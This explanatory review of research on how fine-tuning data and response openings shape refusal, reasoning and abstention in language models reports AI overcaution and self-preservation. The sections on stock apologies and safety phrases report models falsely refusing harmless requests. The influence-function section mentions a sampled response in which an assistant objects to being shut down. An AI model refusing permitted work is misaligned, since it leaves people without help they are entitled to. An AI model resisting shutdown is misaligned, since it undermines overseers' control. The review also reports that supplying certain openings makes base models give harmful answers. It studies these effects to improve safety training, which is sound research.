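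Experiments show that training a model to explain its answers can weaken its reliance on an irrelevant cue. In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) selected training examples so that an irrelevant feature, such as text length, perfectly matched one of two labels. They then trained GPT-3 either to give the label alone or to write an explanation first. When the test data lacked this correlation, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell by 20.3 points on average after training on labels alone, but by only 4.9 points after training with explanations. Explanations helped less when the model judged whether social media posts were offensive, where they reduced the correlation between post length and the model's verdict only from 0.77 to 0.67. The models trained with explanations also wrote them during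 the test, whereas the rationale-only models of Kim and Kim usually answered harmless requests directly.

Fixed wording can also mislead safety classifiers, which label text as harmful or harmless. Feng, Zang and colleagues found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) that classifiers judged text partly by its refusal wording when all or almost all training examples with that wording were labeled "harmless". Classifiers trained on more varied data did this much less.

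### Evidence for reliance on cues

Kim and Kim looked for signs that the statement had this effect in the Llama model by measuring the entropy of its prediction for the first token of its reply. Entropy is zero when the model gives one token all the probability. On AdvBench, entropy was 0.04 after training on statements and rationales and 1.11 after training on rationales alone. On XSTest-Safe, it was 0.25 and 0.84, respectively. These results fit the explanation but hardly test it, because a model that starts every refusal with the same words will have near-zero entropy at the first of them, even if it recognizes harmful requests entirely by their intent.

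They also blanked out one token of the request at a time, recorded how the entropy changed, and inspected the results for 79 XSTest-Safe requests by hand. In the model trained with statements, they judged the influential tokens to be risky words in 48 cases, meaningless in 24 and meaningful in 7. In the rationale-only model, they judged them meaningful in 78. This is closer to the claim, but the first token of the response has a different role in each model. In the model trained with statements, it mostly determines whether the response is an apology. In the rationale-only model, it begins an answer about the subject of the request, so words about that subject naturally affect it. The categories also overlap. For example, "kill" is both the risky word and the main verb in a question about killing a Python process.

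In a more direct experiment, Kim and Kim tied the statement to a keyword. They chose 256 harmful requests that contained "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot", and made five training sets, one for each keyword. In each set, they added a statement only to the roughly 51 answers whose requests contained that keyword. The other answers had only rationales. They tested each model on 50 new harmless requests per keyword. The table gives Llama's compliance in percent. The middle column averages the four models trained with statements on a different keyword.

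| Keyword in the harmless request | No statements in training | Statements with another keyword | Statements with this keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80 | 83 | 70 |
| kill | 82 | 82.5 | 76 |
| money | 60 | 42 | 36 |
| steal | 64 | 65.5 | 52 |
| shoot | 88 | 88.5 | 72 |

For every keyword, compliance was lowest when the statement was paired with that keyword in training. It dropped an average of 11 points more in Llama, and 8 to 15 points more in the other three models, than when the statement was paired with other keywords. The requests and rationales were the same in all five training sets, so this is good evidence that a model learns to associate the statement with a word, or at least with the kind of request that contains it.

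The statement also had an effect that did not depend on the keyword. Llama's compliance with harmless requests about money fell by 18 points even when the statement was paired with "drugs" or "shooting", although Kim and Kim describe compliance on the other keywords as comparable. In Gemma, adding the statement to a fifth of the safety answers lowered average compliance across all five keywords from 67 percent to between 54 and 60 percent. This effect fits the explanation based on K better than one based on particular words. The experiment also made one word an unusually good predictor of the statement, which few words would be in ordinary safety data.

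### Sameness of wording or lack of information

If a repeated opening is enough to cause the problem, one that isn't an apology should cause it too. Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every answer in the rationale-only set, and Llama's compliance with XSTest-Safe fell from 71 to 44 percent, almost as low as with the apology. Asked how to fix a cracked pipe, the model trained with this prefix recommended a plumber, while the rationale-only model explained how to use epoxy putty. The effect varied between models. Qwen complied with 73 percent of OKTest, compared with 76 percent without the prefix and 55 percent with the refusal statement.

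Replacing the refusal statement with 15 different phrasings should then help, since no single phrase would be so common. This change raised Llama's compliance with XSTest-Safe from 39 to 55 percent, but left Gemma's at 44 percent. In Mistral, it raised compliance with the harmful requests in AdvBench from 1 to 10 percent. In every model, varying the wording helped less than removing the statement, so repetition of an exact phrase cannot be the whole cause.

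More repetition also had mixed effects. When Kim and Kim increased the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048, compliance on XSTest-Safe fell from 48 to 16 percent for the Llama model trained on statements alone, but stayed near 70 percent for the one trained on rationales alone. Safety examples became a larger share of the training data for both models, so the larger share cannot explain the difference. In Gemma and Qwen, the gap between the two conditions hardly changed.

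The comparison between generic and specific rationales gave the most consistent results. Neither type contains a refusal statement, but compliance on XSTest-Safe was 12 to 14 points higher with specific rationales in all four models. Naming the act makes the answers more varied, but it also identifies which part of the request called for a refusal, which a stock phrase does not. The 15 phrasings added variety without that information and helped less, which suggests that the information matters. However, the phrasings varied only the opening of the answer, while the specific rationales could name the act several times, so the two are not perfectly comparable.

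### Length, reasoning and the judging of refusals

Length does not explain the result, even though rationales are longer than statements and longer answers give the model more to learn from. When Kim and Kim kept only the first sentence of each rationale, the average length fell to 98 characters, compared with 89 for statements alone. With these shortened rationales, the four models complied with 69 to 74 percent of XSTest-Safe prompts, compared with 31 to 56 percent for statements alone. The condition with the longest answers, a statement followed by a rationale, was among the worst.

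A more serious concern is how Kim and Kim judged the replies. For harmless requests, they told the judging model to count any reply containing a refusal, disclaimer or ethical caution as a refusal, even if it went on to give the requested information. For example, they classed a reply to a question about scoring a goal in football as only superficially compliant because it apologized for having no physical abilities before offering shooting tips. A model trained to begin with an apology will produce more replies like this, so part of the measured gap may be a difference in how the replies are worded.

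They checked the judge against human ratings of 550 replies and found close agreement, but all of the replies came from the rationale-only Llama model, which had not learned to apologize. The human raters also had somewhat different instructions, which let them count a reply as compliant if it provided the information directly, with no rule that a disclaimer disqualified it. The two standards should differ most on replies from the models trained with statements, which the human check did not cover. Rejudging with GPT-5.1 does not resolve this, because it followed the same protocol as the original judge. Applying a looser standard to the rationale-only replies raised compliance on XSTest-Safe from 71 to 81 percent, and the increase could be larger for models that apologize before helping.

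This concern applies less to the comparison of specific and generic rationales, since neither version teaches an apology. Independent work also makes it unlikely that judging accounts for the whole effect of explanations. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 15 base models on 1,800 general examples and 200 harmful requests. They paired the harmful requests with either a standard refusal or a short reflection on the request followed by the same refusal, so both versions taught the same refusal wording. With reflections written by GPT-4, Llama 2 70B's compliance with XSTest-Safe rose from 64 to 96 percent. A smaller Llama 2 model made fewer false refusals as the share of safety examples with reflections increased.

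The models of Si and colleagues also learned to write a reflection before answering alarming requests, so some of the gain may have come from reasoning while answering. Putting the statement at the end of an answer may have helped for the same reason, since the model reaches it only after writing the rationale. When Kim and Kim added "Let's think step by step" to the test prompts, the compliance of the Llama model trained on statements and rationales rose only from 39 to 41 percent. A general instruction to reason was not enough to undo the effect of an opening statement, perhaps because the model still began with the apology.

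### Refusals learned without requests

Models can learn to refuse without seeing the training requests, which any explanation based on cues in those requests has to account for. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, trained base models on answers alone, with every request removed. The models refused unsafe requests at rates approaching those of models trained on requests and answers together. They could not have learned in fine-tuning which words in a request go with a refusal. The answers explained the safety policy behind each refusal, so they indicated which subjects to refuse, but the models needed their pretraining to recognize those subjects in a user's request.

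Kim and Kim also found that the statement had this effect without fine-tuning. They gave base models a prompt with five example exchanges, three of them about safety, and edited only the safety answers. Llama complied with 52 percent of XSTest-Safe when those answers had a statement and a rationale, and with 81 percent when they had only a rationale. The base model probably already associated the apology with a cautious kind of assistant, perhaps from chatbot refusals in its pretraining text, and the examples elicited that behavior. Three examples are too few to teach a model which words reliably go with refusals.

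Fine-tuning on stock phrases may partly do the same, although the keyword experiment shows that it can also create new associations. Researchers could help separate the two effects by removing the requests from training, as An and colleagues did, and then comparing answers with and without the statement. Any false refusals that remained could not come from cues in the fine-tuning requests.

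## How a response's opening words come to govern refusal and reasoning

A model that opens its answer with an apology will probably go on to refuse, whatever the request was. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the chat and base versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The chat version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time. The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the instructions, but to only 2.1 percent when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training mainly had to make the model start with a refusal, because the base model could already continue one.

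They also compared the two versions' predictions at each position k of an answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D_k=\sum_v \pi_{\text{chat}}(v|x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v|x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v|x,y_{<k})}$$

where x is the request, y with the subscript <k is the answer so far, and v runs over the possible next tokens. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. It was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so safety training had changed the model mostly at the start of its answers. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain that the model has little to learn from later tokens that it can already predict. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) similarly points to a training signal that fades along the answer.

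These explanations assume that a response's opening words steer the rest of it. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) edited training data to find out where this effect comes from. Their edits concerned reasoning, but they also studied refusal.

### An opening that makes a base model reason

Wang and colleagues worked mainly with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model and MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model solved 42 percent of them on its own. When the researchers began each response with a period, a blank line and the word "Okay" and let the model write the rest, it solved 78 percent. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 75 percent.

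The probability that a model gives a particular response to a prompt x is

$$p(c,y|x)=p(c|x)\,p(y|x,c)$$

where c is the opening and y the continuation. Supplying the opening bypasses the first factor and leaves the second as it was, so the base model must already have had the ability to reason this way. Reinforcement learning seems to have acted mostly on the first factor. In one training run, it raised the probability of the "Okay" opening from 0.14 to 0.65. When the base model continued openings written by a reinforcement-trained model, it solved 78 percent of the problems. When the trained model continued the base model's openings, it solved only 44 percent.

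Ten random openings also made responses longer, but accuracy with them was only 27 to 47 percent, so length alone does not explain the gain.

The mid-training data may explain why "Okay" works. Ettinger and colleagues included worked reasoning in that data, mostly reasoning traces, which are long solutions written by other models. The traces made up about 7 percent of the 100 billion tokens, and 83 percent of the traces begin with "Okay". The habit probably comes from the models that wrote them. According to *Mid-Think* (2026), reasoning models commonly start with "Okay" or "Alright", and developers use their output to train new models. However, this evidence shows only a correlation between how common an opening is and how effective it is.

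### Replacing "okay" with "chicken"

To test for a causal link, Wang and colleagues repeated mid-training on a 10-billion-token version of the data. They trained one model on the original text. For a second, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. For a third, they kept that replacement and also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in a collection of short questions and answers, so that "Okay" now introduced this material instead. The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems each model solved with each opening word, which followed a period and a blank line.

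| Opening | Original data | "Okay" renamed | "Okay" renamed and redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| Okay | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| Chicken | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |
| Hmm | 30.4 | 37.5 | 40.2 |
| Alright | 30.9 | 37.8 | 40.1 |

With the original data, "Chicken" led the model to invent a problem about chicken nuggets. After the renaming, the model continued with "so I need to" and solved the problem it was given. Accuracy rose from 2.4 to 37.2 percent.

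Wang and colleagues started all three training runs from the same checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at the end of pretraining, and used the same training recipe, data order and random seed (the number that fixes the random choices). Only the edited text differed, so it must have caused the differences between the models, rather than ordinary variation between runs.

The models shared a seed, so it is unclear how much the result would vary with another one, and the reported error ranges cover only repeated sampling from the finished models. But the effect is large, and it recurred in other experiments. After training on all 100 billion tokens, accuracy with "Chicken" was 77 percent in the edited model and 18 percent in the unedited one. Renaming "Alright" to "Duck" had a similar effect, as did both kinds of edit in another open model, SmolLM3.

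The 35-point rise overstates how much "Chicken" helps, because the original model did worse with that opening than with none. The renamed model scored 14 points higher with "Chicken" than with no supplied opening, about the same gain as "Okay" gave. Its score with no supplied opening was also almost 10 points higher than the original model's. The edited models began with a solution more often, but Wang and colleagues did not establish why.

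The renamed model still treated "Chicken" as a bird or a food in most places, including the middle of a sentence. But at the start of a sentence, where "Okay" had often appeared, the model sometimes treated it like "Okay". For example, given "Dinner was almost ready. Chicken", the model continued with someone going to get a coat.

### Why the old cue survived

The renaming removed "okay" from mid-training and cut the probability of the model opening with "Okay" after the blank line from 0.15 to about 5 in 10 million. Opening with "Okay" still raised accuracy to 38.3 percent. In terms of the formula above, the edit nearly eliminated p(c|x) for "Okay", but the word's effect on the continuation remained.

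This is probably because the effect began before mid-training. "Okay" already improved accuracy at the end of pretraining, when the model tended to continue it with "so I'm not sure", and mid-training strengthened the effect. The results for "Hmm" also suggest that pretraining played a role. "Hmm" opens only 13 of 148,607 traces, but it worked almost as well as "Okay" with the original data. The model may have learned in pretraining that such words introduce thinking aloud, and then applied what it learned from the traces to all such words.

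Deleting a pattern at one stage of training therefore may not remove its effect. A developer also cannot rule out the effect by counting how often the model uses a word. A count of "Okay" in the renamed model would have suggested that the cue was gone, although it still worked when someone supplied it. Counting can help show when a habit began. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted "wait" in Olmo 3's answers to mathematics problems and found 0.04 uses per thousand tokens after pretraining and 4.03 after mid-training. The increase links the habit to mid-training but does not identify which training examples caused it.

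Redirecting the cue was far more effective than removing it. When the training examples used "Okay" to introduce short questions, the model responded to a supplied "Okay" by writing an unrelated question and answering it, and accuracy fell to 0.2 percent. The other openings still worked, so the edit had not damaged reasoning in general. In a version of SmolLM3 with more reasoning traces in its data, redirection cut accuracy from 25.1 to 2.4 percent when "Okay" followed a blank line, but accuracy was still 25 percent when "Okay" followed the marker that opens a reasoning trace. The redirected examples had taught the model a new use of "Okay" at the start of ordinary paragraphs without changing its use elsewhere.

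### Opening words and refusal

Wang and colleagues then gave the released Olmo 3 base model the 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest. They sampled eight responses to each and used the WildGuard classifier to label refusals and harmful content. Without a supplied opening, the model refused 56 percent of the unsafe prompts and 5.5 percent of the safe ones. When they supplied an apologetic opening, it refused more than 99 percent of the unsafe prompts and about 89 percent of the safe ones, including a question about how to kill a Python process.

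The "Okay" opening that had helped with mathematics made refusal more selective. The model refused 82 percent of the unsafe prompts and only 4 percent of the safe ones. In the examples Wang and colleagues print, it reasoned about the request before responding. It planned an explanation for the Python question and described a dangerous request as serious and illegal. The 4 percent figure may be slightly too low, because 19 percent of the responses to safe prompts reached the length limit and some may have been cut off before a refusal.

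Other openings made harmful answers more likely than supplying no opening did. One of them was also a form of "Okay", with different spacing before the word. The deliberative opening helped only in Olmo. In two Qwen base models, it reduced refusals of unsafe prompts, while an apology had much the same effect as in Olmo.

### Comparing hidden states with training sources

To connect the openings to training data, Wang and colleagues recorded hidden states at one layer of the model for its responses and for about 12,700 training documents. For each state in a response, they found the ten most similar document states and noted what kind of source each came from. On mathematics problems, opening with "Okay" moved the responses closer to reasoning traces, opening with "To" moved them closer to mathematical exposition, and opening with "Answer" moved them closer to short questions and answers.

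The renaming gives some support for this measure. In the model trained on the original data, reasoning traces made up 36 percent of the nearest neighbors after "Chicken". In the model trained on the renamed data, they made up 79 percent, about the same as after "Okay". But similarity does not guarantee the matching behavior. The opening "Problem" moved responses toward documents about how to reason, yet the model solved only 6 percent of the problems when it began with that word.

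To study refusal, Wang and colleagues added training documents with paragraphs that begin "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". The apologetic opening moved responses toward these documents, though this is partly built into the comparison, since they took the documents' hidden states at those phrases. Both forms of "Okay" moved responses toward reasoning traces, but the model refused more than twice as many unsafe prompts with one form as with the other. Responses with the deliberative form stayed closer to the traces, which supplied 11 to 16 percent of their neighbors later in the response, compared with 4 percent for the other form. Still, the kind of source alone would not have been enough to predict which form led to refusal.

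The link between training data and refusal is only correlational, because Wang and colleagues edited the data for reasoning, not for refusal, and tested the retrained models on mathematics and coding. The base model may have learned to refuse from other parts of mid-training. About 1 percent of the mix came from the fine-tuning data of *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier Allen Institute project. That data includes safety examples and harmless prompts chosen to prevent false refusals. Replacing "okay" would have left the refusals in the safety examples almost unchanged.

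Running XSTest on the renamed model would be an easy next step. If opening with "Chicken" made its refusals as selective as opening with "Okay" does, the association with reasoning traces would be part of what supports selective refusal. Testing the role of the apology would require a new edit that replaces "I'm sorry" with an arbitrary phrase in the training refusals.

### Openings in reasoning models

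Opening words still matter after a model has been further trained to reason. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that such models reasoned at greater length about school mathematics when forced to begin with "Okay" or "Alright" than with "To" or "First".

In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied refusal in models that had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1. On harmful requests, the extent to which the models' hidden states pointed in directions associated with refusal dropped sharply at the first token of the response, which was usually "Okay" or "Alright". In Olmo, a similar opening word accompanied selective refusal, so the word's effect seems to depend on what each model has learned to write after it.

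Starting the response with a single safety-related word, such as "Safety", reduced harmful answers from 49 to 20 percent in one model and from 37 to 4 percent in another. The opening therefore affects refusal in these models, but these results don't show which training examples gave it that effect.

*SAFEPATH* (2025) trains a model to begin its reasoning about harmful prompts with a short safety phrase. When Yang and colleagues tested this method on a model based on Llama, harmful answers on one benchmark fell from 37 to 3 percent, but the error rate on XSTest, their measure of false refusal, rose from 5 to 75 percent. In a Qwen model, it rose only from 2 to 9 percent. A safety phrase that developers add on purpose can thus spread to harmless requests much as a stock apology does, though the extent varies greatly between models.

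## Tracing abstention to examples with influence functions

A model can't know the answer to some questions, such as who will win an election in 2060. It can make up an answer, or it can abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer because the question can't be answered reliably. Abstention is a useful test of honesty because a made-up answer presents a guess as knowledge. But a model that claims not to know the capital of France isn't honest either, so the test must also include answerable questions.

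In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues looked for the fine-tuning examples that lead a model to abstain. They scored every example with an influence function, edited the highest- and lowest-scoring examples, and retrained the model to see whether it abstained more or less often.

### Deriving the score

Influence functions come from 1970s statistics. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them into machine learning as a way to avoid retraining a model for every example.

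Suppose there are N training examples, z₁ to z_N. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with weights θ predicts the desired answer in example z. Training looks for the weights that minimize the average loss, J(θ). If one example zᵢ gets a small extra weight ε, the best weights become

$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\left[J(\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z_i,\theta)\right],\qquad J(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}L(z_j,\theta)$$

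At a minimum, the slope of this objective is zero in every direction. With ∇ standing for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each weight, this means

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta(\epsilon))=0$$

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z_i,\theta)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\theta)$$

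H is the matrix of second derivatives of J, known as the Hessian or curvature matrix. It measures how quickly the average loss rises as the weights move away from the minimum.

The last step is to choose a number f(θ) that measures the behavior, such as the log-probability of an abstaining answer. By the chain rule, the influence of zᵢ on f is

$$I_f(z_i)=\frac{df}{d\epsilon}=-\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta)$$

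where ⊤ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the product is a single number. The gradient on the right describes how the example pushes on the weights. Multiplying by H⁻¹ weakens the push in directions where the rest of the data hold the weights firmly in place, and strengthens it where they don't. The gradient of f then converts the movement of the weights into a change in behavior. Without H⁻¹, the score would be a product of two gradients, much like the similarity K that Lu and colleagues used to study how refusal spreads.

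A positive score predicts that giving the example more weight will strengthen the behavior. Each example starts with weight 1/N, so setting ε to −1/N deletes it and setting ε to +1/N doubles its weight. The derivation assumes that J has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that the change in weight is tiny.

### A model with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and abstains on any question with probability p = σ(θ), where σ is the logistic function. It trains on ten unanswerable questions, two paired with abstentions and eight with made-up answers, so the best fit is p = 0.2. Let f be log p.

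The slope of f is 1 − p, or 0.8. The loss is −log p on an abstaining example and −log(1 − p) on a made-up one, with slopes of −0.8 and 0.2. The curvature H is p(1 − p), or 0.16. The two kinds of example therefore have influences of

$$-0.8\times\frac{1}{0.16}\times(-0.8)=4\qquad\text{and}\qquad-0.8\times\frac{1}{0.16}\times0.2=-1$$

Dividing by N = 10 gives the predicted change in log p for each edit. The table compares the predictions with the results of retraining.

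| Edit to one example | Predicted change in log p | Predicted p | p after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an abstaining answer | −0.4 | 13.4% | 11.1% |
| Double the weight of an abstaining answer | +0.4 | 29.8% | 27.3% |
| Delete a made-up answer | +0.1 | 22.1% | 22.2% |
| Double the weight of a made-up answer | −0.1 | 18.1% | 18.2% |
| Rewrite a made-up answer as an abstention | +0.5 | 33.0% | 30.0% |

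The predictions are nearly exact for the made-up answers but less accurate for the abstaining answers, because there are only two of those and deleting one is a large change.

The last row uses an extension by Koh and Liang, who treat replacing an example as removing the old version's influence and adding the new one's. Here, this means adding 1 and 4 and dividing by 10. Rewriting a made-up answer raises p by 10 points, while deleting it raises p by only about 2, because deletion only removes a push against abstention, while rewriting also adds a push toward it.

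### Approximating the curvature

For a model with 7 billion weights, H has 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns, or 49 quintillion entries, far too many to compute or store. Koh and Liang avoided constructing H by estimating its effect on one gradient at a time. This can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and must be repeated for every new behavior.

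*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) replaced this procedure with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It ignores interactions between layers, so each weight matrix gets its own block of H. The block for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would still have 281 trillion entries.

To shrink the block, EK-FAC uses the fact that the gradient for a weight matrix at one token is the product of two lists of numbers: the inputs to the matrix, a, and the slopes of the loss with respect to its outputs, δ. If a and δ vary independently, then

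$$H_{\text{block}}\approx\operatorname{mean}(a\,a^{\top})\otimes\operatorname{mean}(\delta\,\delta^{\top})$$

where the means are over the data and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The two factors, A on the left and S on the right, have only 4,096 rows and columns each. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so a computer only needs to invert the two small matrices.

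a and δ are not actually independent, so this estimate of the amount of curvature can be wrong. EK-FAC keeps the directions given by the eigenvectors of A and S, but remeasures the curvature along each one as the average squared gradient. It stores about 50 million numbers for the block instead of 281 trillion. It also adds a small constant, known as damping, to every curvature value to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero.

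Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as the older procedure and much faster. However, retraining would have taken too much compute, so they checked EK-FAC against a substitute for retraining that is closer to what influence functions estimate.

### From four patients to millions of passages

Koh and Liang could sometimes trace a behavior to a few training examples. They trained a model to predict hospital readmission on 20,000 patients. Only four of the patients were children, and the model made many errors on children. When they computed each training patient's influence on one of these errors, the four children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

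They also found that two image classifiers could correctly recognize the same fish for different reasons. For one, the most influential training images were those with similar pixels. The other had learned the distinctive look of a clownfish, and some pictures of dogs also helped it classify the fish correctly.

Grosse and colleagues found a similar contrast between small and large language models. They took a response in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down and searched for pretraining passages that made that response more likely. In the 810-million-parameter model, the top passages shared words with the response, such as "continue" and "existing", but were about church history and coalition politics. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages shared few words with the response but had a related theme. They included a scene with a lonely ship's computer and a story about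 a man close to death in a desert.

Four children accounted for the hospital model's errors, but no similarly small group of passages accounted for these responses. In the eight responses that Grosse and colleagues plotted, no passage reached an influence of 1, the level at which an extra copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole response by about 2.7. They concluded that many passages had contributed together. They studied only pretrained models, so their results concern how a model became able to produce a response, not why a fine-tuned assistant would produce it rather than another.

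### Doubts about the scores

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) investigated why influence scores often fail to predict the effect of retraining a neural network without an example. They traced most of the mismatch to three differences. First, retraining starts from scratch, whereas the score describes a change near the finished weights. Second, damping keeps the estimate close to those weights. Third, training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, so retraining also changes the model in ways unrelated to the missing example. The scores were much better at predicting a more local change, in which the finished model adjusts to the reweighted training data while staying close to its existing weights and predictions.

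The best-known challenge to using influence functions on language models comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, then tried to trace its harmful answers back to the harmful examples. Influence methods ranked a harmful example first at least 92 percent of the time with 20 harmless examples, but the best of them did so only 7 percent of the time with 230. Simply choosing the example with the most similar hidden state worked 98 percent of the time.

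Li and colleagues blame approximation errors, uncertainty about whether training had converged, and a loose connection between weights and behavior. To support the last explanation, they note that harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the weights by the same distance, but only harmful fine-tuning made the model unsafe. This is not a strong argument against influence functions, because the influence score depends on the direction of the movement as well as its size. They also used LoRA for fine-tuning and tested approximations other than EK-FAC.

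*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports a more controlled test with different results. Yu, Wang and colleagues taught a Qwen model invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. EK-FAC recovered 70 percent of the right documents when there was one per fact, but only 45 percent when there were 50. Matching hidden states did poorly throughout. A behavior like abstention is probably closer to the 50-document case, since many examples may teach it in different words.

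Yu and colleagues also found that the standard loss underweights tokens that the model already predicts confidently. The gradient for a token contains the factor 1 − p, as in the one-weight example, so it almost vanishes when p is near 1. They recovered 35 to 72 percentage points more of the right documents by removing this factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. This could matter for abstention, because most of a stock phrase is easy to predict after its first few words.

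### Editing the selected examples

Luo and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four open models: the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They fine-tuned each base model on the same 64,000 examples. To define the behavior, they collected 300 questions that a model should not answer, mostly because the answer is unknown or the question rests on a false premise. They paired each question with a short abstaining sentence and let f be the average log-probability of these sentences.

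From each ranking, the researchers took the 1,600 examples with the highest scores and the 1,600 with the lowest. Each group made up 2.5 percent of the data. They then retrained the base model after deleting one of these groups, doubling its weight or rewriting its answers. The questions and the order of the examples stayed the same. Rewritten answers came from either a pool of 80 abstaining sentences or a pool of 20 compliant ones. For comparison, the researchers made the same edits to random groups of examples.

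Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and unstable effects, sometimes the opposite of those predicted, as when deleting top-ranked examples made a model abstain more. Neither larger groups nor other changes in weight gave consistently larger effects.

Rewriting the answers could raise or lower abstention, and it had a larger effect than rewriting random examples. The table shows the effect of replacing answers with abstentions. Recall is the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, and precision is the percentage of its abstentions that were on unanswerable questions.

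| | OLMo 2, 1 billion | Qwen3.5, 2 billion | Gemma 3, 4 billion | OLMo 2, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, no edit | 35.4 | 47.5 | 42.0 | 46.9 |
| Recall, random examples rewritten | 38.5 | 47.6 | 47.5 | 50.2 |
| Recall, top-ranked rewritten | 43.0 | 56.1 | 62.8 | 59.7 |
| Recall, bottom-ranked rewritten | 49.0 | 63.2 | 49.3 | 63.3 |
| Precision, no edit | 66.3 | 74.6 | 72.5 | 77.0 |
| Precision, random examples rewritten | 66.3 | 67.2 | 72.3 | 72.7 |
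| Precision, top-ranked rewritten | 63.1 | 69.4 | 66.0 | 70.7 |
| Precision, bottom-ranked rewritten | 61.7 | 63.8 | 71.7 | 67.7 |

Rewriting the selected examples raised recall by 7 to 21 points, compared with 0 to 6 points for rewriting random examples. The effect also grew with the number of rewritten examples, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

It is less clear that the models became more honest. Overall accuracy at deciding when to abstain stayed within about 1.5 points of the original, so the gains on unanswerable questions came with new errors on answerable ones. The reported averages imply that the larger OLMo 2 wrongly abstained on roughly 11 percent of answerable questions before its bottom-ranked examples were rewritten and 24 percent after. The definition of f may be partly responsible. All 300 target questions are unanswerable, so an example that taught the model to abstain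 on everything would also get a high score.

Luo and colleagues argue that the change was targeted, because recall rose most on questions with unknown answers or false premises. It rose much less on subjective questions and those missing necessary context, where rewriting random examples often worked as well or better. This pattern is good evidence against a uniform rise in abstention, but it only compares kinds of unanswerable question, and the wrongful abstentions were on answerable ones.

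The results in the other direction are also hard to interpret. The compliant sentences promise to help but don't answer the question. A model that learned to reply this way would count as abstaining less, even if it made nothing up.

### Shared wording or a shared idea

Luo and colleagues print one example from each end of the ranking, along with a target question and answer. The question is about how long it will take AI to take over the world, and the answer is that the model cannot answer reliably.

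The top-ranked example is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. The two questions have almost no words in common, but a model could not answer either one. However, the answer about Alice also begins "I cannot provide", so the high score could come from that phrase, the idea of an unanswerable question, or both.

The question in the bottom-ranked example is whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know". The answer compares them confidently but vaguely. It contains no abstaining phrase, so wording shared between the answers can't explain why this example ranks lower than thousands of other ordinary answers. More likely, the model processes the question much as it processes unanswerable ones. But the question also mentions not knowing, so even this example doesn't fully separate wording from idea.

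A larger comparison gives the idea some support. Luo and colleagues trained a probe on separate data to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. Examples from both ends of the ranking were further toward the unanswerable side than the training data as a whole, though the probe may respond partly to wording. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* also gives reason for caution. Schoenegger and Roth found that when different kinds of attribution method agreed, it was partly because of shared words and features of the prompt format.

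Researchers could separate the two explanations by replacing "I cannot provide" in the target answers with unrelated phrasings and computing the ranking again. If the question about Alice kept its place, the shared opening would not explain its high score. Scoring examples against a concept inside the model, instead of against a set of target sentences, would also make the ranking depend less on wording.

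### A place to intervene and a cause

The bottom-ranked examples show most clearly that editing an example can be an effective way to change a behavior the example didn't cause. According to the scores, their original answers made abstention less likely, so they can't be why the unedited models abstained. Yet in three of the four models, rewriting them raised recall more than rewriting the top-ranked examples did. Rewriting replaces the original answer with a new one, and training on the new answer can change the model whether or not it relied on the original.

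This also explains why the sign of the score mattered little when Luo and colleagues rewrote answers to increase abstention. In the smaller OLMo 2, choosing examples by the size of their influence, regardless of sign, worked about as well as using the signed ranking. The sign depends heavily on the answer, which rewriting replaces. Rewriting keeps the question, and teaching abstention is effective on questions that resemble the target questions.

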